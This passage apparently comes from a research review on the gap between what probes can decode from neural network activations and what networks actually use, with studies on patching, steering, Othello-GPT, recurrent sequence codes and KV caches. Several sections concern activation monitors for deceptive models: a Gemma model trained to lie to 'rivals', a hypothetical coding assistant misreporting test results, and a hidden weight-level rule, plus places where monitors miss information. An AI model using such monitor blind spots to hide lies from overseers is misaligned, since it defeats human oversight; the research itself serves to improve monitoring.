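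Steering adds a vector to the activation instead of replacing it:

h′ = h + α*v*

The vector *v* is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, and α sets the steering strength. Steering is a looser test of use than patching because the network produced the patched activation on a real input, while a steered activation may be unlike anything a prompt would produce. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a proof that steering moves activations outside the set that prompts can produce. Steering therefore shows what the later layers can respond to, which may differ from what they normally respond to.

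A probe's ability to read a variable doesn't determine whether the network uses that variable, so four combinations are possible. One network that counts objects contains an example of each.

### A network that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no errors on training or test images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It bases its answer on an extra token, the CLS token, which collects information from the patches.

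They then took an image containing a square and a rectangle, and a copy without the rectangle. In early layers, copying the rectangle's activation into the run on the one-object image raised the count from 1 to 2, as expected, since this amounts to pasting the rectangle back in. But in the middle layers, copying only the square's activation also changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square was in the same place in both images. The reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. The token on the square must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image.

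Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the total count from a single token. On object tokens, the probes were still inaccurate in the middle layers and exceeded 90% accuracy only in the last layers, where patching those tokens no longer changed the count. On the CLS token, the probes exceeded 90% by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the count only in the last layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still moving information from the objects to the CLS token in the middle layers, which can correct a patched CLS token, and that this transfer has stopped by the last layers.

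| | Patching changes the count | Patching has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads the count well | CLS token, last layers | object tokens, last layers; CLS token, middle layers |
| Probe reads the count poorly | object tokens, middle layers | CLS token, early layers |

The bottom-left cell is the worst case for a monitor, which would miss something that affects the output. But the evidence for that cell is weaker than the table suggests. The probes read the middle-layer object tokens poorly, but their accuracy rose steadily through those layers, so they did detect a weak trace.

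The probes also had little training data. Huang and Chang trained them on 750 of their 1,000 images, while each activation contains 768 numbers. With more numbers than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of training labels perfectly, so it may do badly on new images even if the activations contain the information. The same amount of data was enough for the CLS token in the middle layers, so the method could detect a clear signal. Detecting a weaker signal might have required more images, or a different kind of probe if the signal was nonlinear.

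Another possibility is that each object token held only part of the evidence for the total, such as a sign that there were other objects. In one test, the original image had a rectangle and two squares, and the altered one had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activation from the original to the altered image raised the count from 1 to 2 in the eighth and ninth layers, but never to 3, and copying one square's activation as well didn't help. With four objects, copying the activations of the rectangle and any two squares never restored the full count. If the tokens held only partial evidence, a probe for the exact total would do badly on them, even if a probe for that evidence would do well.

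The experiment therefore shows that a probe's accuracy on a token can be a poor guide to the token's influence. The CLS token carried the total in readable form at about the same depth, so the experiment doesn't show that the network's count was hidden. A monitor that read every token would have found the count.

### Steering models to answers that a decoder cannot find

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf looked for the same mismatch in language models. Nadaf tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, putting a verb in the past tense and giving the first letter of a word. For each task, Nadaf made a steering vector, known as a function vector, by averaging a model's activations over 15 prompts with five worked examples each, then subtracting the average over the same prompts without the examples.

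Nadaf's first decoder was the logit lens. A language model's output layer turns the last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies that same layer to earlier activations. The logit lens needs no training, so it can't learn the task by itself. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if, at some layer, its first token was among the ten highest-scoring tokens on more than 10% of prompts. Steering counted as successful if it produced the right answer more than 10% of the time.

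Steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 of the 72 model-task pairings, and both failed in one. Nadaf had expected many pairings in which the lens could read the answer and steering could not produce it, but found only three. In the other ten, steering worked although the lens could not read the answer at any layer. For country capitals in the base version of Llama, steering reached 88.0% accuracy, while the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

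The 88.0% is for the best of eight prompt wordings. The average was 66.5%, which is still a large gap. One of the ten pairings does not meet the study's threshold. Steering the same model to name a thing's category worked 8.5% of the time on average, and worked more than 10% of the time for only two of the eight wordings.

Different scoring rules probably explain part of the gap. At the last layer, the lens reads the model's actual next-token prediction, so it should find the answer there after successful steering. Yet in steered runs on capitals, it found the answer on at most 7.8% of prompts at any layer. Steering counted as successful if the right answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens counted as successful only if it found the answer's first token immediately. A reply beginning "the city of Paris" could therefore count as a success for steering but a failure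 for the lens. Even without steering, the base version of Llama gave the right first letter 17% of the time, but the lens scored zero at every layer.

### The cases that resisted every decoder

Nadaf then trained a small nonlinear network to predict the answers from unsteered activations, and tested it on words or countries not seen in training. Decoding counted as a success only if this network beat a control trained on shuffled answers by at least five percentage points. The decoder recovered five of the ten unreadable answers. The clearest case was the first-letter task in the instruction-tuned Gemma, where the decoder's top ten guesses included the right letter 91.2% of the time, compared with 34.6% for the control.

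The control also prevented six false successes. On a task about the colours of objects, the decoder scored 82% to 88% on every model, but the control did at least as well, scoring 88% to 99%. There were only about eight colours and the decoder had ten guesses, so it could score highly without using the activations.

For the same reason, a decoder's failure on the colour task is almost no evidence that the information is absent. When a control that ignores the activations already scores near the maximum, even a decoder that reads the colour perfectly may not be able to beat it by five points. Three of the five pairings on which every decoder failed are colour tasks. In a fourth, the first-letter task on the base version of Llama, the decoder scored 33.1% and the control 30.9%.

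The fifth is the synonym task on the instruction-tuned Mistral, where the decoder scored 4.9%. A positive control suggests that this failure is also uninformative. On capitals in the base version of Gemma, the logit lens read the right answer 93.3% of the time, but the nonlinear decoder scored zero. The decoder had to learn a separate output for each capital and had no training examples for most of the capitals in the test, which is probably why it failed. Many synonyms would cause the same problem. The five pairings are therefore weak evidence that the activations lacked anything a decoder could read.

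### Did steering reveal the answer or create it?

A more basic problem with treating these results as evidence of hidden information is that the lens and the nonlinear decoder read activations from unsteered prompts. The base version of Llama named the right capital only 8% of the time on those prompts, and a model that isn't about to name the capital doesn't need to represent its name.

Suppose an activation represents France, and a later layer's weights map France to Paris only if another part of the activation signals that the prompt asks for a capital. Adding that signal makes the model answer "Paris", although none of its activations represented Paris beforehand.

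Nadaf similarly interprets function vectors as carrying instructions rather than answers. For capitals in the base version of Llama, the vectors worked best at around layer 6 or 7 of 32, which leaves many layers to look up the answer. When Nadaf applied the output layer directly to function vectors, the highest-scoring tokens were mostly meaningless fragments. Steering also worked best on tasks that the models could do fairly well without it.

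If this is right, the two tests concerned different variables, because the decoders tested for the answer and steering changed the instruction. The instruction also had to be linearly readable, because a function vector is the difference between two average activations. By Belrose and colleagues' theorem, some linear probe can beat a constant guess whenever two such averages differ.

Results on other steering vectors fit this explanation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each on five models. The better the logit lens could read the answers, the better steering worked, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. These correlations are partly due to sets on which both the lens and steering failed. Without those sets, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models and at least 0.84 in the other three. Billa's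 vectors pushed the model towards a particular answer and worked only in late layers, so the results don't contradict Nadaf's finding about vectors that push the model towards a task.

In a separate test on a small Gemma model, Billa found that the lens read the correct answer 47% to 95% of the time, depending on the task, when the model was about to answer correctly, but at most 17% of the time when it was about to answer wrongly. The lens therefore mostly detects what the model is about to say, and it may have failed to read the answer on Nadaf's unsteered prompts because the model was not about to give it.

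Failing to read an answer at one point doesn't show that the network won't produce it, because a change to an early layer can make later layers retrieve it. So a monitor that finds no false claim in a coding assistant's activations while it reads a test log can't rule out that the assistant will make one later. But Nadaf's results don't establish that any network relied on a variable that no decoder could read.

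### Readouts that change separately from behaviour

A readable variable may also have little effect on the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to complete strings of nested brackets. The correct closing bracket depends on which open bracket it matches. A probe could partly read how many brackets were open, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that the probe used did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by only 1.4 points.

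The network may still have used the number of open brackets. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys, they found that the same directions helped determine where attention went. Removing a direction at one site can therefore have no effect even if the network uses it at another.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap for a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in a language model. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked them twice, by how closely they matched the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's true-or-false answers. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. When they ranked the features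 on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was much smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%.

Removing the features that only the probe relied on shifted its reading by 24%, while removing the shared features shifted it by only 5%, the reverse of the effect on the model. The reading of a monitor built on this probe could therefore barely change while the model's answers changed.

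In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026), the gap between decoding and steering varied between models. The researchers decoded relations such as Tokyo being part of Japan, then tried to change the model's answer by steering along the same directions. For Qwen3 14B, decoding was right 58% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject, but steering worked only 12% to 55% of the time. Steering can work, since it succeeded 56% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. But the low rates for Qwen could mean either that the model makes little use of those directions or that the researchers steered it badly.

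### How interventions mislead

An intervention can also change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction of an activation.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is +1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both landmarks, but a positive value would make the model output "Paris". If an experimenter takes the Colosseum activation, (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with that of the Eiffel Tower activation, (1, 0), the result is (0, 1), and the model outputs "Paris". The patch used a difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to activate a normally inactive pathway through the second. This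 can make the diagonal direction appear to store the landmark's location. Copying the whole Eiffel Tower activation gives (1, 0) and doesn't change the output, which shows that the earlier effect came from the patch and not from how the model normally uses the activation.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP layer of a real model, where earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream. Huang and Chang avoided this form of the illusion by copying each token's whole activation. Their patched runs still combined tokens from two different images, but the count moved towards the source image's count in both directions. Disruption alone would not easily explain that.

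Even a real effect may not be specific to the variable researchers have in mind. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes a chess-playing transformer and a probe for pinned pieces, which can't move without exposing their king to attack. Patching along the probe's direction changed the model's evaluation of positions. But patching at the same strength along a nearly perpendicular direction, for the broader concept of a king in line with an attacking piece, had a larger effect. The model's recommended move rarely changed.

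Null results from interventions are as fallible as null results from probes. *PatchLens* concludes from an unchanged output that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere, but the output could also stay the same because the copied value does not fit its new context, because several circuits do the same job, or because a variable is spread over more than one activation (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

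Networks can also compensate for damage. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another made up for some of the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes part of this apparent repair to opposition already present in the undamaged model. If one component adds 3 to an answer's score and this causes a second to subtract 1, the total is 2. Removing the first component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 2 rather than 3, and the experiment understates the first component's contribution.

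Removing a component can have no measured effect when another component is fully redundant with it. Suppose either of two components can supply the coding assistant's output layer with the information that a test failed. An experimenter who removes them one at a time would see no change and conclude that the assistant uses neither. Copying either component's activation into a run that lacks both would reveal its role. If the output needs both components, removing one has an effect but restoring only one does not. Swapping activations in both directions, and in groups as well as singly, therefore detects more of the components a network uses. A positive control also helps. Huang and Chang's failed patches in the last layers are more convincing because the same swap had worked in the middle layers.

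## Cases where a different decoder or different labels found the variable

When a probe misses a variable that a network uses, the problem may be the probe. In each case below, one probe read the variable poorly or even in reverse, while another read it almost perfectly from the same network. The better result came from redefining the variable in one case, building a special decoder in another, and changing the training examples in the last.

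### Black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next move. Its input was only lists of moves, never a board, yet its top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the top prediction of another copy, trained without any games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

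A network that makes legal Othello moves probably keeps track of the discs. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than their 27% error on a network with random weights. A small nonlinear probe cut the error to 1.7%. Its error on random weights stayed around 25%, so the probe was not simply working out the board by itself.

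They then adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe reported that one disc had changed colour. The network's predictions followed the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The network was therefore using its encoding of the board, which they concluded was essentially nonlinear.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes on the same network with different labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player whose turn it is and the opponent's discs. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the 98.7% that a nonlinear probe reached with the old labels.

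A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so the old labels had created an exclusive-or problem, which no linear probe can solve. Even the first linear probes' 75% accuracy overstates what they could read, because they were close to chance on disc colour. About half of the squares in the data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would also be right about 75% of the time.

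Nanda and colleagues also checked that the network used the redefined variable. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.10 errors per position. Some attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) attended only to every second move, which is what a network would need to separate one player's moves from the other's. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* later used another method and found more evidence that language models trained on Othello games represent the board.

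The earlier findings were both correct. The activations did determine the colours, and no linear probe could read them well. The mistake was to attribute the linear probes' failure only to the network's code for the board, when it also depended on how people describe a board. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves has little use for colour as such. Nanda and colleagues compare this to finding a neuron that encodes the square of the distance between two objects. One could call that a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, depending on which quantity one considers natural. Newton's law of gravity, for example, uses squared distance.

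### A sequence stored by size

Redefining the variable doesn't always make a code linear. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps all its memory in a single vector, its state. The networks read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then had to repeat them in order. Those with a state of 64 numbers repeated 97% of sequences perfectly, so the state at the end of the input must have contained the sequence. A linear probe on that state scored 1%, and a small nonlinear network scored 4%.

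The networks were storing the order of the tokens as a series of sizes. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, and the state is a single number. The network adds +1 for A and −1 for B at the first position, 40% as much at the second and 16% at the third. The sequence ABB becomes

1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44

To recover the sequence, the network reads the sign to identify the first token, subtracts that token's contribution and repeats. Since 0.44 is positive, the first token is A. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second is B. Adding back 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is B too. This works because the later tokens' combined contribution is always smaller than that of the token before them. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next.

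A linear probe reading a single number can only set a threshold. When the eight possible states are ordered from highest to lowest, the third token alternates A, B, A, B, A, B, A, B, so the best threshold identifies it 62.5% of the time, even though the number determines all three tokens. A nonlinear decoder could in principle learn which ranges of values correspond to each token, but these ranges become narrower and more numerous with every position.

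In the real networks, each token has its own direction in the 64-dimensional state, the same at every position. The gates that let new input into the state gradually close over the sequence, so later tokens enter with a smaller magnitude. During recall, the network receives each token it produces as its next input, so it can subtract that token from the state.

The researchers built a probe that does the same. It identifies the largest token, subtracts it at the scale learned for that position, and moves on to the next.

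| Size of the state | Linear probe | Small nonlinear network | Peeling probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 256 | 89% | 98% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Random guessing would get a single token right one time in 30, which is more than 1%, so these scores presumably count whole sequences. The linear probe may therefore have decoded the first token or two quite well.

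As a positive control, Csordás and colleagues trained more networks of the same size that did not receive their own output during recall and so could not peel. These networks learned a different code, and a linear probe read 89% of their sequences. The probe had therefore failed on the original networks because of their code, not because 64 numbers were too few or there was too little training data.

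An intervention confirmed the explanation. To replace one token in the stored sequence, the researchers subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both scaled for that position. The network then repeated the altered sequence 87% of the time. This fell to 21% when they held constant the parameters that control how the scale changes with position. The standard method, swapping linear subspaces, almost never worked.

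They first looked for a separate subspace for each position, then for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Both explanations failed, and they thought of sizes only when they saw the gates closing gradually.

The code has limited uses because the tokens can be read from it only in a fixed order. Larger networks had room for linear codes and learned them. The researchers did not test transformers. Still, besides the circular code for days of the week, Lee and colleagues list spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition, found in three language models with roughly six to eight billion parameters.

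### The truth and the answer the task calls for

A probe with suitable labels and a suitable form can still learn the wrong thing from its training examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game in which the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the bit and supplies a code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The code changes from trial to trial so that the letter doesn't give away the bit. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation.

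A linear probe trained to read the bit on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. It read the final layer just before the answer. A second probe, trained on both kinds of trial, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

It would be natural to conclude from the first probe that the model had learned to hide the truth. But the training examples could not have taught that probe what "true" meant:

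| User | Secret bit | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials the last two columns are identical, so training a probe to detect the truth produces the same probe as training one to detect the answer the task calls for. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. On rival trials the columns are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two variables must add up to 1. The failed truth probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for detecting the answer the task called for. Testing it on new ally trials could not have exposed the problem, because the two variables agree there as well.

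An AUROC of 0.006 is also far from what a missing signal would produce. Each run had about 150 rival trials for testing. If they were evenly split between the two bits, a score with no information would have an AUROC between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of samples. At 0.006, the trial with bit 0 scores higher in 99.4% of pairs containing one trial of each bit, so the score is as informative as one with an AUROC of 0.994.

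Reversing the probe's sign wouldn't fix the monitor, because the probe would then be right about rivals and wrong about allies. An operator could only choose the right sign by knowing in advance when the model was lying. Averaging can also make reversed readouts look like missing information, since AUROCs of 0 and 1 on two models average 0.5, which is chance. In one of Jayabahu's comparisons, three runs with the same model gave 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531, so one was clearly reversed and two were near chance.

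In four trained models, the two probes' weight vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer, so the second probe was not just the first with its sign reversed, which would give −1. Jayabahu did not keep the second probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so the experiment doesn't establish that the second probe decodes the bit correctly for both kinds of user.

Reading an earlier layer would have helped too. The first probe ranked rival trials correctly in the middle of the network and reversed the ranking only later, at around layer 26 of 42 in one run. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, similarly found that linear probes on the middle layers usually still gave the right answer in models trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. But someone with only honest examples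 couldn't tell at which layer the probe starts to follow the model's answer instead of the truth.

### The same trials read in opposite ways

The choice between two equally good probes can matter as much as the choice of examples. Jayabahu gave 15 system prompts about how to answer rivals to Llama-3.1-8B, without training the model further. Jayabahu trained one probe on the ally trials from one prompt and froze it, then refitted a probe on the ally trials from each of the other 14 prompts. On rival trials for those 14 prompts, the refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000.

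On one prompt, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the rival trials, however, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen probe had 0.986. Both probes used the same activations, so the difference came entirely from the probes. A researcher who refitted the probe for every prompt could easily have concluded that this prompt made the model hide the truth.

Freezing a probe does not always work. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both kinds of trial in the original game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on this version, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

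### How far the result goes

The prompt stated the secret bit, so the successful probe may have been reading a copy of the input. The version with the comparison is some evidence against this. In the Gemma model trained to lie, probes could read the stated bit by layer 4. In a Gemma model instructed to lie but not trained to, probes for an inferred bit were at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. However, the instructed model lied on only about half of the rival trials, and three attempts to train a model to lie reliably about an inferred bit failed.

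The better probe was also trained on about 700 examples and the other on about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data. More ally trials would not have separated the two variables, so the labelled lies are the more likely reason for the improvement, but the experiment doesn't measure how much they contributed.

Aliasing does not always produce a reversal. Two trained models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and in those models the probes trained on ally trials had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu therefore does not claim that aliasing explains why other researchers' deception probes scored below chance.

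### What each repair has to guess

Othello-GPT could have produced the same kind of reversal. On black's turns, "black" and "mine" are the same label. A linear probe trained only on those turns would classify the discs almost perfectly, but on white's turns it would almost certainly label black discs white. Whether the remedy is a new definition or more varied examples depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. The probe already works well for finding whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, but a researcher who wants the disc's colour also needs to know whose turn it is.

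Redefining the variable keeps the decoder simple, so a success is more informative about the network than about the probe. But there is no limit to the definitions one could try, and the linear probe's failure did not indicate that "mine" was the right one.

A wider decoder avoided this guess in Othello, where a nonlinear probe found the discs before anyone had thought of labelling them "mine" and "yours". But the same kind of decoder failed on the GRUs, where only a decoder designed around peeling succeeded. A wider decoder also needs more data. In Lee and Kondor's test of agreement between a subject and its verb, a probe that could use every product of two inputs had AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.87, while one limited to a single product of two weighted sums had 0.90 to 0.96. The first can represent everything the second can, but it fitted its training data almost perfectly and did worse on new examples.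 Both took as input 60 scores, from 30 linear probes on each of the two words, and probes on the raw activations did worse still. The best probe therefore relied on the researchers' guesses about which inputs to use and how they combine.

No decoder, however wide, can resolve perfect aliasing, because the two variables give the same label on every example it sees. Different examples can resolve it if someone guesses which other variable the probe might be tracking and finds cases where the two differ. Suppose a developer trains a probe to detect failed tests, using only honest reports by a coding assistant. In those examples, the log shows a failure exactly when the assistant reports one, so the probe may learn to track the assistant's claim instead of the log. It would then be wrong whenever the assistant lied about the result. To prevent this, the developer needs labelled false reports,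 which may not exist for a model that nobody has yet caught lying.

Interventions can test some of these guesses. In Othello-GPT and the GRUs, changing the newly found variable changed the output as predicted. But pushing the trained Gemma model along Jayabahu's successful direction, even by more than the typical length of its activation vectors, turned at most 2 of 1,000 lies into true answers. The bit was readable along that direction, but the experiment gives little reason to think the model used it there.

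In all of these cases, the researchers had evidence that the variable existed, so they had reason to keep looking after the first probe failed. Othello-GPT made legal moves, the GRUs repeated their sequences, and Jayabahu had put the secret bit in the prompt. A developer looking for a hidden intention usually has no such evidence, and so no clear sign that the decoder or labels were wrong.

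## Information kept outside the activations a probe reads

Even a probe with the right form and labels will fail if it reads a vector that doesn't contain the variable. A language model can keep information in at least three other places: the keys and values cached for earlier tokens, its weights, and the text it has already written. A null result at one token is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent, unless the model would have moved it into the vector being probed by that point.

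### One fact on its way to the last token

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced facts through Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In their stories, two people each fill a container without seeing what the other does. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains. The prompt ends with a colon, and the model then answers "coffee".

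To find out at which layers the colon's vector contained the drink, the researchers replaced it with the colon's vector from a second story. That story had different drinks and introduced the people and containers in the opposite order, so the right answer was its first drink, tea. When they copied the vector from layers after the 56th, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer", the first drink in the original story and the wrong answer to both stories. At those layers, the vector held a pointer to the first drink rather than the drink itself, and later layers used the pointer to retrieve the drink from the original story.

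A probe trained to name the drink from the colon's vector would therefore probably fail at layer 45 and succeed at layer 60, though it might find an unused trace of the name before then. A probe trained to distinguish "first drink" from "second drink" should already work at layer 45. Until the model fetches the drink's name, that information is at the drink's own token, which may be hundreds of words back in a long prompt. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because the story comes before the question. Labelling facts so that later tokens can find them takes less work than preparing an answer to every possible question.

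### What the cache contains

Changing a model's cache can change its answers even when the text stays the same. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then replaced a few cached values linking Alice's name to her place in the family with values from a prompt about a woman called Daisy. The model still identified Beth as Alice's daughter, but now said that Beth's mother was Daisy.

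The cache may not contain everything that follows from the prompt. To test whether models work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter before anyone asks, Qin and colleagues replaced the activations for the second statement with those from a prompt in which Beth was Alice's mother. If the model had already worked out how Carol was related to Alice, the transplanted activations would have carried the wrong relationship. In most tests the answers still fitted the original first statement, so the model had combined the two statements only when the question required it. In some of the family-tree tests the answers shifted towards the other prompt, so models sometimes do part of this reasoning before the question. A probe that looks for "granddaughter" before the question may therefore find nothing because the model has not yet worked out the relationship, even though it will answer correctly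 when asked.

Information in the cache can be easy to read. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear readout of one layer's cached vectors, choosing from the model's whole vocabulary, typically identified 50% to 80% of the tokens, and at least 20% at the worst layer. A token's identity is probably easier to read than a belief or an intention.

A monitor that reads every token's activations doesn't need to read the key-value cache too. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* shows that an engineer can delete the cache and recompute it from those activations without changing any output token. In a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, this requires storing 5 kilobytes per token, compared with 136 for the cache. Combining information across tokens is harder, because a probe that scores each token separately can detect a conflict between a test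 log and a false claim only if some token's activations already contain information about both.

### Rules in the weights and notes in the text

The cache lasts no longer than the conversation. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) contrasts this short-term memory with the longer-lasting memory in the MLP weights. Those weights hold facts and habits from training, most of which have no visible effect on any given prompt.

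Suppose training has taught the coding assistant to report success whenever the log mentions a certain customer. A single ReLU unit could implement this rule, with input weights that activate it only when the customer's name appears and output weights that push the report towards success. On every other prompt the unit outputs zero, so an otherwise identical assistant without those output weights would have exactly the same activations, and no decoder could tell the two apart. Real training changes many weights at once, so it would probably leave some trace on other prompts, but that trace might not be readable. To find the rule, someone would have to supply the right customer's name or work out from the weights what the unit does.

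Text is the easiest store to inspect. A reasoning model may write "three tests failed" in its private notes and consult that sentence when it writes a report. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) explain in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that many systems delete these notes after each turn, while some newer ones keep them. A monitor that reads only the activations at the end of the report could miss the sentence, but a person or program that reads the notes would find it.

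### Where the comparison with the brain holds

A suitable cue can bring back an item that is absent from the activations at the current token, as in activity-silent memory. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) connects attention with psychological theories in which forgetting can be a failure of retrieval, as when a word is on the tip of the tongue. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) suggests that the brain, like a transformer, may use separate representations for storing memories and for finding them.

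The comparison fails on the point that matters most for monitoring, because EEG cannot measure the strength of synapses, whereas an engineer can copy every number in a cache. Cached information is therefore hidden only from a monitor that doesn't read it, and a designer can change a monitor that reads just the last token.

Unlike a temporary synaptic trace, a cached key or value stays the same until the system deletes or compresses it. If the cache is lost, the system can rebuild it from the weights and the text. Engineers can also copy a cache and run the model on a different question from each copy, which is impossible with a person's memory. The weights are more like long-term memory. Engineers can record them completely too, but the record doesn't reveal what the model would do on an untried prompt.

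### Do models store information in advance?

If models prepared what they were going to say well before saying it, a monitor could detect a lie before the model wrote it. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two reasons why activations at one token might help with later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something it doesn't need yet because it will be useful later. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and this happens to help later too.

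In ordinary training, an error at a late token also adjusts the computations at earlier tokens, which encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without this feedback, so that each position learned only to make its own prediction. They first used an artificial task in which pre-caching should help. The model read a series of random numbers and usually had to repeat the current one, but sometimes had to add up a sine function of each of the previous ten. Computing each sine when its number arrives is much easier than computing ten at once. When 30% of the positions required the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.0030 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes on the ordinary model found each sine at its own position, before the model needed it.

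Ordinary text gave a much smaller difference. A GPT-2 model had a prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier tokens had an error of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of using earlier tokens, which favours breadcrumbs. But the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested (2.8 billion parameters). *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports breadcrumbs. In Gemma 2, features that helped mainly with later tokens contributed less to a linear forecast of upcoming words than features that helped with the next token.

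Rhyme is a better test of planning, because a poet has to choose the words of a line so that it can end on the right sound. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, linear probes predicted the second line's rhyme much better from activations at the line break before it than from activations at the tokens after the break. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of completions to the other rhyme. In the other models it had almost no effect, while replacing the activation at the last word of the first line worked well. Those models still used the rhyme information at that word, even though probes could also decode it at the line break.

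Other studies find more planning in larger models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering towards a different rhyme also changed the words leading up to it in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, steering changed those words no more than random sampling did. *What's the plan?* (2026) finds evidence of implicit planning in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on artificial grammars prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while those trained to find paths prepared further ahead.

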